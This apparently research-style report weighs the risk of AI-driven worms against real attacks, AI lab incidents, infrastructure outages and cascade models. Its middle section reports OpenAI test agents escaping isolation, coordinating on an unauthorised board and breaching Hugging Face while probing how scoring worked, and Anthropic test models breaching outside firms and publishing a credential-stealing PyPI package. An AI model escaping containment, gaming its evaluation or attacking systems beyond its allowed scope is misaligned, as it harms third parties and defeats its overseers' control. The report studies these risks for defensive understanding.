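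PROMPTFLUX is the closest of the cases here to an AI worm, because it also tried to copy itself to USB sticks and shared network folders. But it was still in testing and had no way to break into a computer. PROMPTSTEAL was built to steal data.

Newer malware of this type mostly uses the model after the break-in. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes a program that steals a victim's passwords, receipts and files, then asks Claude to rank the person's valuables by how much a thief could get for them. It doesn't use the model to spread to other computers. If Claude refuses, the program tries two other models, and it still works if none of them answers. It then deletes itself.

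### An attack server left open

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) contains the strongest evidence so far of attackers automating the break-in itself. Google's analysts found a system of several AI agents, which they called exploit_agent, on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. When the makers of popular website software announced a patch, the system compared the old code with the new, worked out which flaw the patch fixed, drafted an exploit and launched it. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Google had never before seen attackers fully automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws.

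In May, Google reported that criminals had used AI to build a working zero-day exploit, but errors in how they set it up probably hindered its use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

Some coverage claims more than Google did. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an intrusion with no human at any stage, but Google's quoted words cover only finding and exploiting flaws. The server also held stolen data and scripts for exploring a victim's network and installing back doors, but it isn't clear who or what ran the scripts. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google gave no number of victims and did not establish that the stolen data came from the system's exploits.

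Google also expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. This forecast suggests that Google doesn't think it has just found one. Google also has a commercial interest in the threat, since Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that it introduced a new AI security product in response.

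Exploit_agent does not meet the test for self-sustaining spread. It attacked from the operator's server, and nobody has reported it installing copies of itself on the websites it entered. A back door lets an intruder return to a website but does not find other websites to attack. Google has not named the operator, who may still be active.

An attack can also be autonomous at one stage and depend on a person at the next. Unit 42 investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who had a DeepSeek model choose targets and start attacks by itself, while he gave it orders through Telegram. The damage Unit 42 could confirm came from flaws he exploited by hand.

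### ARTEX

ARTEX is a free program that security testers can use to attack a network with its owner's permission. Its developer published it in July 2026, and criminals were using it by August. The user chooses the target and describes the goal in ordinary language, then a group of agents plans and carries out the attack. ARTEX has no model of its own, so it must connect to one such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek.

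The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert dated 13 November, reports that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attackers mostly used DeepSeek's cheaper models, partly because these showed no reluctance when told the work was a security test.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that Microsoft has seen several Chinese and North Korean state groups using ARTEX. The article also lists an attack that took European Commission systems offline among the reported ARTEX cases.

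Victim counts are uncertain because early reports often mixed up attempted and successful attacks. According to the FBI's alert, one campaign gained access to more than 2,250 customers of a cloud backup service, but the version in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) has "attempted sign-ins" instead. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. That is about 7 percent of those targeted.

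Accounts of a Chinese espionage group called Vapor Panda differ even more. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. iAfrica reports that it attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. Both cite the security company CrowdStrike, and the figure of 140 probably includes attempted breaches.

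The attacks did real harm even if the lower figures are correct. Attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations. Most of those attacks involved ARTEX.

ARTEX has spread quickly, but only because people copied it. Others already had copies when the developer withdrew it on 8 October, and by late November one security company had counted more than 130 variants. Researchers have also found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers. People copied Mirai in much the same way after its creators published its source code. But each copy of Mirai looked for new devices to infect, while ARTEX works only on the targets its user gives it and stops if the user's server shuts down.

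The missing step, which Palisade tested, is for an agent to install a working copy of its own software on a machine it has captured. ARTEX is much smaller than a language model, so a copy would need only the program and access, possibly stolen, to a model.

### Stolen access to models

In 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, handled several cases in which attackers broke into a company's cloud account and ran AI models at its expense. Help Net Security reports that the charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. Thieves resell such access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens.

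At $25 per million tokens, $100,000 buys four billion tokens. Anthropic's 15 television boxes would need about 325 years to produce that many. A worm running on stolen accounts could use far more AI computation than one running only on cheap household devices, but only until somebody noticed the charges. In one case, a botnet made millions of requests with leaked credentials and lost its access after about 24 hours.

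Between 3 October and 5 November, decoy computers run by Amazon's researchers recorded a campaign in which AI agents searched for the keys that give customers access to commercial models. The Vanguard USA quotes Amazon as calling this a "self-sustaining operation", because the agents used stolen keys to run the inference needed to find more keys. Amazon had only moderate confidence that the agents were running on ARTEX. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that Amazon also could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved outside its decoys.

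The operation financed itself but didn't copy itself. Its supply of stolen keys would grow if each key paid for the discovery of more than one other before its owner cancelled it, just as a worm spreads if each infected machine infects more than one other. But a stolen key doesn't start an agent on a new computer. The attackers still had to run the agents themselves, and somebody could shut the agents down.

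Another intruder did move the AI work onto a victim's machines. SecurityBrief US reports that this attacker entered a company's cloud account, set up tools for running models there and requested more graphics hardware. This is some evidence that criminals can capture computing power outside a laboratory, as the laboratory worms needed to do. Nothing suggests that the stolen machines then attacked others. Google disabled accounts connected with several of these campaigns.

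### Accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known case of AI agents breaking into a real company happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. Some of the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

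The agents were apparently trying to do well on the test. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and copied private test data into a public dataset. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

OpenAI supplied the 1,200 agents and their computing power, so 700 is the number of agents that joined in, not of copies that spread. Neither OpenAI nor METR is reported to have found an agent installing its model on Hugging Face's machines. Switching off OpenAI's servers would have ended the attack.

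OpenAI's delay in noticing the attack is more worrying. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on the 19th. It then worked out that its own agents were responsible and moved to contain them. In November, California sued OpenAI over its safeguards. OpenAI rejects the allegations.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reports that Anthropic found its models had broken into systems at three organisations. Anthropic says the models did not escape. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company running the tests, had left them connected to the internet.

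In one of these tests, the model Mythos 5 wrote a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI, the main public registry of software for the programming language Python. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package stole credentials there and used them to reach more of the company's systems.

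This is the closest either laboratory is known to have come to releasing a worm. One upload put the package on 15 machines, but none of them is reported to have passed it on. To be a worm, the package would have needed to publish itself again from those machines, as Shai-Hulud does.

Another Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it determined that the account it had entered was unrelated to the test. Anthropic halted the tests that could reach the internet while it reviewed how it ran them. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses on its public models, and says those safeguards would have blocked all of this activity. An attacker can also switch off the safeguards on an open-weight model.

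### Less time to patch

Google found that exploits and newly disclosed flaws both nearly doubled in number between January and August 2026. It counted an average of 8 zero-day exploits a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August.

August may account for most of the rise in zero-days. Otto gives an average of 11 a month for earlier in 2026, but the Hindustan Times gives 11 as the average for the year. If that figure covers January to August, the average for January to July was about 9.4, not much above the 2025 average.

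Individual cases are better evidence of how soon attackers use a flaw after it becomes public, which none of these figures measures. After two flaws were disclosed in PaperCut, a system that offices use to manage printers, security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that a campaign that began four days after disclosure hit hundreds of organisations. The attacker probably used AI to build the exploits and choose the targets.

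If people install a patch at a constant rate, Halstead and Righetti's estimates of patching times imply that 52 to 90 percent of machines are still vulnerable four days after its release. Between almost none and 22 percent are still vulnerable after two months, which is about how old the patch that would have stopped WannaCry was when the worm spread. An exploit that arrives in four days therefore has at least four times as many targets as one that takes two months.

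A slow AI worm would lose much of this advantage as owners updated their machines. But if it could turn each new patch into an exploit, as Google says exploit_agent did, it could switch to a new flaw as owners fixed the old one.

AI does not reliably write working exploits. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online, most of them probably written by language models. They did not work, but security teams still had to check them.

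According to the Hindustan Times, cyberattacks in October caused refrigeration systems in French supermarkets to fail, and most of these systems were older models that no longer received updates. The newspaper doesn't attribute the attacks to AI, but an AI worm could exploit unpatched equipment like this for years.

### How far the cases got

The table compares the cases with the first four links between a worm and a catastrophe.

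| Case | Copied itself to new machines? | Adapted to its targets? | Reach | Essential services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Tried to, in testing | Rewrote its own code | No known outbreak | None known |
| Exploit_agent | Not reported | Wrote exploits from new patches | Unknown number of websites | None known |
| ARTEX | No, people copied it | Yes | Hundreds of organisations | Banks and government systems |
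| Amazon's key thieves | Not reported | Probably | Unverified | None known |
| OpenAI's agents | Not reported | Yes | Dozens of servers at one company | None known |
| Mythos 5's package | Ran where others downloaded it, with no onward copying reported | Little | 15 systems | None known |

None of the cases is known to have reached the last two links, a cascade of failures and a slow recovery. The case for the fourth link is also weaker than it looks in the table. The FBI lists energy and healthcare among the sectors that ARTEX users have attacked, but it doesn't name a hospital that they breached. Stealing a bank's customer records also doesn't stop the bank from processing payments.

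The attackers have made most progress on adaptation, which used to require a skilled person, and little on self-copying, perhaps because they don't need it. An attacker can use one server to run many agents against many targets, see the results, change the goal and stop the attack. Releasing a worm means giving up that control, and it attracts attention, as Conficker did. Self-copying is more attractive to someone who expects to lose the server or who cares more about causing damage than making money.

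### What nobody would have seen

Many of these discoveries depended on luck. Google found exploit_agent because its operator left a server open, and more careful operators may be running similar systems. Anthropic's earliest break-in happened in April, but the company did not disclose it until the end of July. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Few companies have records of AI agents' actions like those OpenAI and Anthropic have, and many would rather not publicise a break-in.

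Investigators could also see an AI worm without recognising it. They usually find the commands an intruder ran, and these may look the same whether a person or a model wrote them. A worm that carries several gigabytes of model weights would be easier to identify than one that sends short requests to a commercial service.

People also blame AI for failures it didn't cause. In mid-November, within days of the FBI's alert, outages hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic and several large banks, and some people suspected AI. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence of a connection. IBTimes UK reports that investigators traced the air traffic problem to the installation of a router, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity.

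The lack of a reported outbreak is good evidence that no AI worm has spread as fast as Slammer or WannaCry, because worms that fast disrupt networks within hours. It is much weaker evidence against a slow worm. If a worm started on one device in mid-October and the number of infected devices doubled every four days, it would have reached only about a thousand by late November. Researchers might also be unable to count infected devices the way they did for Kimwolf, because a worm that carried its own model might not report to anyone.

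## Infrastructure failures and what they show about dependence

A power station has two kinds of computer network. One runs the machinery. Its sensors measure pressure or voltage, and small, rugged computers called *programmable logic controllers* respond by opening a valve or stopping a turbine. Operators watch the process and send commands from a control room. The other is an ordinary office network, where staff log in, read email, send bills and plan maintenance.

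Security guides recommend keeping the two apart, but companies still have reasons to connect them. Managers want production figures, turbine manufacturers want to service their machines remotely, and grid operators have to supervise unstaffed wind farms. Many companies also rent their email, login and scheduling systems from a cloud provider. An intruder can use any of these connections.

An infection can therefore stop a physical service either by reaching the control equipment or by disabling the office systems the company needs to use its machinery. The second is much easier for a worm, because office computers are numerous, similar and well connected.

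### Reaching the control equipment

Stuxnet, which researchers identified in 2010, is the best-known worm to have damaged industrial machinery. It spread between Windows computers through USB sticks and local networks, since the control network at Iran's uranium plant in Natanz apparently had no internet connection. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers, most of them in Iran. Nearly all were unharmed because Stuxnet acted only where it found a particular arrangement of Siemens controllers and motors. At Natanz, it changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

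Stuxnet showed that a worm can get into an isolated plant, but its developers had to know that plant in great detail, and they reportedly tested the worm on real centrifuges first. The same code would have been useless against a waterworks.

Attackers manually carried out the attack on Ukraine's power grid on 23 December 2015. They had been inside the office networks of three regional electricity distributors for months and had stolen the passwords staff used to reach the control systems. That afternoon they logged in and switched off around 30 substations, while some operators watched the cursor move on their own screens. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also wiped computers, disabled the devices linking the substations to the control rooms, and flooded a customer telephone line with calls.

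The distributors sent crews to the substations to close the switches by hand, and power returned within one to six hours. Repairing the control systems took far longer, and the companies ran parts of their networks manually for months.

A year later, the Industroyer malware did the switching itself, cutting off one large substation near Kyiv. The capital lost about a fifth of its electricity for a little over an hour, until engineers again restored it by hand. The industrial security company Dragos later argued that the attackers had also tried to disable protective devices so that restoring the power would damage equipment, but this attempt failed. The more automated attack did less harm than the manual one, though its target was much smaller.

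### Thirty Polish power sites in one day

A more recent case, in Poland, is the most relevant to worms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, describes attacks on 29 December 2025, during cold and snowy weather. They targeted at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers.

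At the wind and solar farms, the attackers ruined the controllers that the grid operator uses to supervise each site. The operator lost contact, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating. CERT Polska thinks that the attackers could have interrupted generation too, but that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 sites had stopped.

The attackers could hit so many sites because the sites were badly secured in the same way. Every one had a login page that was open to the internet and did not require a second proof of identity, and much of the equipment still had its factory-set password. The controllers came from two manufacturers, but this gave little protection because the attackers could log into both kinds. Where the computer that displayed a site's status had a different password, the attackers failed to guess it and the computer survived.

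A script did some of the destruction automatically, working through the devices at a site in order of network address and stopping if it failed on one. The Toronto worm, which tried again after failures and sometimes rewrote its own code, might well have continued. The Polish case is therefore better evidence of what a simple script can do to control equipment than of what an adaptive worm could do.

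At the large heating plant, the attackers tried to erase the company's computers. They had stolen privileged accounts and could reach most of its network, but security software detected the malware and blocked it.

The attackers got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that they went from a compromised wind farm into a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with its sites. Through that network they reached one of the heating plant's controllers, which had a factory-set password. They spent about a week exploring. On 29 December they stopped and locked several controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment.

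The staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups at about 7:30 in the morning, while the attackers were still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity. The staff at first blamed contractors doing maintenance that day, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened. An operator who thinks a contractor made a mistake doesn't warn other plants, so a slow attack on many sites could go unrecognised for some time.

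The private mobile network is probably the most worrying detail, because its operator had set it up so that any device could contact any other. CERT Polska found that this setup was common in Poland and believes it is common abroad. In such a network, a wind farm's router can directly contact devices at an unrelated heating plant.

CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group linked to Russia's domestic security service, the FSB. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the security companies Dragos and ESET blamed a different group with moderate confidence. Either way, skilled people spent weeks or months preparing, and the power stayed on. An AI worm might do that preparation at hundreds of plants at once, but it would still have to find plants where stopping a controller interrupts service for longer than staff take to reload the controller.

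### Disabling the systems around it

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from Texas to New York, and supplies about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American east coast. On 7 May 2021 its staff found a ransom note on an office computer. Criminals had got in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. They are not known to have reached the computers that run the pumps, but the company shut down the whole pipeline within about an hour of finding the note.

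The company told Congress that it shut down the pipeline to keep the malware from spreading to the control systems. Some journalists reported that it did so because the attack had disabled the billing system and it could not tell how much fuel to charge each customer for. Both may be true. In either case, a working pipeline stood idle for five days because of an attack on office computers.

Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin. The Justice Department later recovered most of the bitcoin, which had lost value by then. The criminals supplied a tool to unlock the files, but it was so slow that the company relied largely on its own backups. Colonial restarted the pipeline on 12 May, and deliveries took several more days to return to normal.

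More than 10,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel. Panic buying caused much of this, as drivers bought fuel faster than lorries could deliver it. Colonial's staff ran one section of the pipeline by hand while the fuel at that end lasted. Fuel already in storage also eased the shortage, but it would not have made much difference if the shutdown had lasted a month instead of five days.

NotPetya showed how losses like these reach companies that were never infected. The economists Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva estimated that customers of infected firms lost $7.3 billion. They used records of which companies buy from which to identify the customers of large firms that the worm had hit directly, such as Merck and FedEx. They then compared the change in these customers' profits after June 2017 with the change at similar companies that did not buy from an infected firm. The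 comparison helps separate the worm's effect from other causes of changing profits, most of which should affect both groups alike.

By this method, the customers lost about four dollars for every dollar the infected firms reported losing. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost more. Many coped by spending cash reserves or drawing on bank credit lines, and some changed suppliers permanently.

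That multiplier could be too high. If a customer lost sales to a rival in the comparison group, the customer's loss and the rival's gain would both widen the gap between the two groups. For example, if an affected company loses $10 million of profit and a comparison company gains $2 million of it, the method records a loss of $12 million, although the two companies together are only $8 million worse off. The error would be small if there were many comparison companies and they sold mostly to other buyers.

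The factor of four also shouldn't be applied to a global attack, because nobody knows whether indirect losses per infected firm would be larger or smaller. The customers in this study could turn to suppliers and banks that still worked, and losses might be larger if an attack disabled those too. But many customers would be infected themselves, and a factory that has already stopped loses nothing more when its parts fail to arrive.

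### Failures without an attacker

Accidents show dependence more clearly than attacks do, because nobody chooses the victims for their importance or stops when the damage grows too large. Four recent accidents each hit many organisations at once.

| Failure | Reach | Until the fault was under control | Until service was mostly normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | 78 minutes | About six days | About $5.4 billion at the largest US companies |
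| Amazon cloud, October 2025 | Thousands of companies | Under 3 hours | About 15 hours | $38 million to $581 million in insured losses |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Users in 74 countries | About 15 hours | About 24 hours | No reliable total |
| US air traffic, November 2026 | 17 of 22 regional control centres | Under 5 hours | About three days | More than 18,000 cancelled flights |

In every case recovery took longer than control of the original fault. For CrowdStrike it took about 110 times as long.

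CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and updates itself automatically. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that crashed each computer that received it, and crashed it again whenever it restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. The others could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so in most cases somebody had to go to the machine, start it in a special mode and delete a file. If this took 15 minutes per computer, repairing the 8.5 million affected computers would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 people working for a year. It took only days because thousands of organisations did the work at the same time.

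Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected less than 1 percent of Windows computers. The update did so much harm because CrowdStrike's customers are mostly large organisations, including airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Organisations without CrowdStrike's software were unaffected, so the variety of security products in use limited the damage.

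The 2024 CrowdStrike outage is the closest comparison for a fast worm that disables computers. It hit about 13 times as many machines as NotPetya did by Halstead and Righetti's estimate, and the known losses were similar to NotPetya's or smaller. That is fairly reassuring about what happens when 8.5 million computers fail for a few days. But the outage's victims had advantages that NotPetya's did not. The faulty update erased no files, repair instructions were public within hours, and a repaired computer stayed repaired.

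The Amazon failure of 20 October 2025 began in the company's data centres in northern Virginia. Two automatic processes interfered with each other and left the entry for a database service blank in an internal directory. Software could no longer find the database, which many of Amazon's other services depended on. Engineers corrected the entry in under three hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual servers had built up a backlog it could not clear. Engineers had to slow incoming requests for much of the day. The failure disrupted Snapchat, Signal and some British banks.

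Amazon divides its cloud into regions so that a fault in one leaves the others running, and most of them did keep running. But this separation doesn't protect services that depend on the failed region. Customers who had everything in Virginia could not easily move that morning, and a few of Amazon's worldwide functions also depended on Virginia.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure on 12 November to a hidden defect in the servers through which users reach their email. The defect had caused no trouble for more than three months. That day, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, an automatic system had moved traffic from the Teams chat service onto the same servers, and usage in North America was at its peak. The combination triggered the defect, and servers began to freeze.

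The network then sent each frozen server's work to the servers that remained, which also froze, so a common-mode failure became a cascade. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding in under two hours, although El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) applies the figure only to North America. A separate fault disabled the safeguard that should have contained the failure, and the overload spread worldwide.

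Restarted servers froze again under the backlog of traffic. Each one needed five steps, including two restarts, before it could go back into use. El Cronista also reports that Microsoft began retrying undelivered messages for 48 hours instead of 24. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, so without that change some messages would probably have bounced. Microsoft found no permanently lost business email.

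The effects outside Microsoft were widespread but mostly mild. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reports that Teams messages and meetings largely kept working. Some British police forces lost email and online reporting, and told people with urgent concerns to telephone. An Egyptian news report, Sada El-Balad's *عالم بلا مايكروسوفت.. عطل يضرب عملاق التكنولوجيا ويشل أعمال الملايين* ("A world without Microsoft", 2026), says that hospitals and schools in Britain and Australia went back to paper and telephones. Paper can replace these systems for a day if staff remember the procedure and the forms are already printed.

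### A flood of messages in the air traffic network

While Microsoft was recovering, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures nationwide. A technician from L3Harris, the company that runs the FAA's communications network, had been installing a router at a remote radio site in Arkansas. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the network then received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made its older equipment unstable and interrupted radio and radar data.

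That is not much traffic compared with an early Slammer infection, which averaged 4,000 scans per second from a single machine, 16 to 20 times as much. The comparison is rough, because a connection attempt can put more load on the equipment than a Slammer packet did, and the FAA's network is separate from the public internet. But a worm that got inside a network like this could disrupt it without any knowledge of aviation, and even by accident, much as Slammer stopped cash machines.

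Technicians blocked the Arkansas site and another in Texas, and switched off one function on about 60 similar routers. Nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that controllers guided them to safe landings using the radio and radar channels that still worked. Flights in Canada continued normally, according to The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026).

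Stopping departures was a precaution, like Colonial's shutdown, and caused most of the visible disruption. The FAA let flights resume at 8:15 that evening, but aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* reports more than 11,500 flights cancelled or delayed two days later, on Sunday. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) cites Reuters figures of over 18,000 cancellations in three days and 1.5 million affected passengers. The FAA says the stop did not cause all of the first day's cancellations.

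The cause is still in dispute. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that "we had a bad installation." Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that L3Harris attributed the failure to two incompatible types of router and said a recent change from copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse. L3Harris said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the router brand Juniper, said it had received no such request, according to Travel Noire.

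### Restarting a grid from nothing

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. The voltage on the Spanish grid had risen too high, and power stations disconnected themselves to avoid damage. This pushed the voltage up further, so more disconnected. Spain lost about 15 gigawatts of generation, equal to some 60 percent of its demand, in about five seconds. The lines to France then disconnected automatically, which kept the failure from spreading to the rest of Europe.

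Restarting a grid, or *black start*, is hard because most power stations need electricity to start. Their pumps, fans and control systems have to run before the generator does. Operators therefore begin with the few that can start on their own, usually hydroelectric dams, where a battery or small diesel generator can open the gates and falling water does the rest:

1. Operators open switches to divide the dead grid into sections, so that the first power station doesn't try to supply the whole country.
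2. A dam starts and energises one line.
3. Operators connect a small block of customers to it, then another, adding generation to match.
4. The line carries power to a larger station, which can now start too.
5. When two such islands are stable, operators match their voltage and the timing of their alternating current, and join them.

Supply and demand have to stay almost equal throughout the restoration. If a dam that can produce 100 megawatts suddenly has to supply a district that draws 130, its generator slows down, protective devices disconnect it and the island goes dark again. Demand is also hard to predict after an outage, because refrigerators across the district all start at once.

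France began supplying power to Spain within about 15 minutes, and Morocco soon after, so Spanish operators could rebuild the grid outwards from live lines as well as from their dams. Portugal had to start with a dam and a gas-fired station of its own, and its first attempts failed. Portugal restored its transmission grid shortly after midnight and Spain at about four in the morning, less than 16 hours after the collapse.

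Spain's main employers' organisation estimated that the blackout cost about €1.6 billion, or 0.1 percent of the country's annual output. Newspapers linked at least seven deaths to it, including those of a family poisoned by generator fumes, and the true number is probably higher.

The blackout happened on a mild spring day, automatic disconnections had protected the equipment, and the operators' computers still worked. If a worm had erased those computers, operators would have had to carry out the same sequence by telephone, with someone at each substation to work the switches and read the meters. Mobile networks in Spain and Portugal gradually failed during the afternoon as their batteries ran down. Grid companies have their own communication lines, but those depend on batteries too, and if operators haven't restored power before the batteries run out, doing so the next day is much harder.

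### What a long attack would strain

Crews restored power by hand in Ukraine in 2015, when they had to visit only about 30 substations. Switching a substation back on takes one visit, but running it without remote control may require somebody to be there all the time. Covering one site around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so a company with 1,000 substations would need about 4,200. The substations that the attackers entered at the Polish wind and solar farms normally have nobody on site. Companies have also cut staff who were no longer needed because of remote control, and fewer of the remaining staff have ever run the equipment by hand.

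Regional boundaries would give less protection in a global attack. Power from France helped restart Spain's grid, and American airlines could plan around a failure that stopped at the Canadian border, because in each case a neighbouring country was unaffected. A worm that had spread for weeks before acting could disable systems in many countries on the same day, and each country would then need its own engineers at home. Such a worm would probably not stop every grid, though, since grid companies use different equipment and have defended it with varying success.

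The more sites an attack damaged, the worse the shortage of spare parts would be. A hypothetical manufacturer that keeps 200 controllers in stock and makes 500 a month could replace those at 30 wind farms within days, but replacing 10,000 would take about 20 months. Companies with good backups can often avoid replacing controllers, because one that an attacker has only stopped can work again after a reset, as at the smaller Polish heating plant. Corrupted controllers may need repair in a workshop. Large transformers are the hardest to replace because delivery takes a year or more even in normal conditions, though none of the computer attacks described here destroyed one.

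Repairs would also have to outpace the attacker. After the CrowdStrike failure, each repaired computer left fewer to fix. During a worm outbreak, an administrator who restores a computer before closing the worm's route may have to restore it again, and if the worm is adaptive, it may be hard to know which route to close. The usual solution is to disconnect the whole network and clean it before reconnecting anything, which works but keeps the service down in the meantime.

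None of these failures interrupted a service for much more than a week, so they are weak evidence of what happens when stocks of fuel, medicine and cash run out. The longest test has been in Ukraine, where Russia has attacked power stations and substations with missiles and drones since October 2022, doing far more physical damage than malware ever has. Ukrainians have endured long blackouts, but engineers have repeatedly restored the grid, and people have adapted with generators, batteries and scheduled power cuts. Ukraine has relied partly on transformers and electricity from European neighbours whose own grids were working.

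## Models of cascading failure and insurers' loss scenarios

No failure so far has stopped electricity, communications and payments on several continents at once. Physicists have simulated linked networks to find out whether they could collapse that completely. Insurers, who might have to pay for part of the damage, have tried to estimate the cost of a disaster on that scale.

### Two networks that need each other

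The best-known model comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published the following year. It has two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station powers the one computer that controls it, so if either fails, the other does too.

The stations also have random links to one another, and so do the computers. A node (a station or a computer) works only while its links connect it, directly or through other nodes, to the main body of its own network, the *giant component*. A failure then spreads in rounds:

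1. An accident destroys some power stations at random, and the computers that relied on them fail.
2. Without those stations, some others lose their connection to the giant component. They fail, and so do their computers.
3. The computers have different links from the stations, so these losses isolate a different set of computers. They fail, along with the stations they control.
4. Failures pass back and forth until no more nodes lose their connection, or until nothing is left.

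Suppose each node has k links on average and a share p of the nodes survives the accident. Let P be the share still working when the cascade ends. The chance that none of a node's links leads to a working node is e^(−kP), so in a single random network

P = p·(1 − e^(−kP))

With two networks, a station needs a working neighbour and so does its computer, which squares the bracket:

P = p·(1 − e^(−kP))²

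Both equations have the solution P = 0, meaning total collapse. A single network also has a positive solution if p is above 1/k, which is 25 percent when nodes have four links on average. Two interdependent networks need p to be at least 2.4554/k, or about 61 percent. (The abstract of the 2009 version prints the constant as 2.445, but the derivation gives 2.4554.)

The table shows the results for very large networks with an average of four links per node.

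| Destroyed by the accident | Still working, single network | Still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |

A single network loses working nodes gradually as the initial damage increases, but the interdependent pair collapses suddenly, from 31 percent of its nodes working at the threshold to none just beyond it.

The collapse can slow down partway through and then speed up again. If the accident destroys 40 percent of the nodes, the equations give 53 percent still working after the first round, 43 percent after the second and 39 percent after the third. Around the eighth round, with about 30 percent of nodes left, each round destroys only about 1.5 percent of the original network. The losses then accelerate, and by the fifteenth round nothing works. Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex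 Networks*, suggest that defenders could stop a cascade with few resources during the slow phase. But a round has no fixed length in the model, and on a real grid it might last seconds.

Hubs also give less protection when two networks depend on each other. A single network with a few very well-connected nodes normally survives random failures well, because they will probably miss those hubs. In a pair of interdependent networks, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other, and the hub fails when that node does. Buldyrev and colleagues found that among pairs with the same average number of links per node, those with links spread most unevenly were the easiest to destroy through random failures.

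### Does a power grid behave like this?

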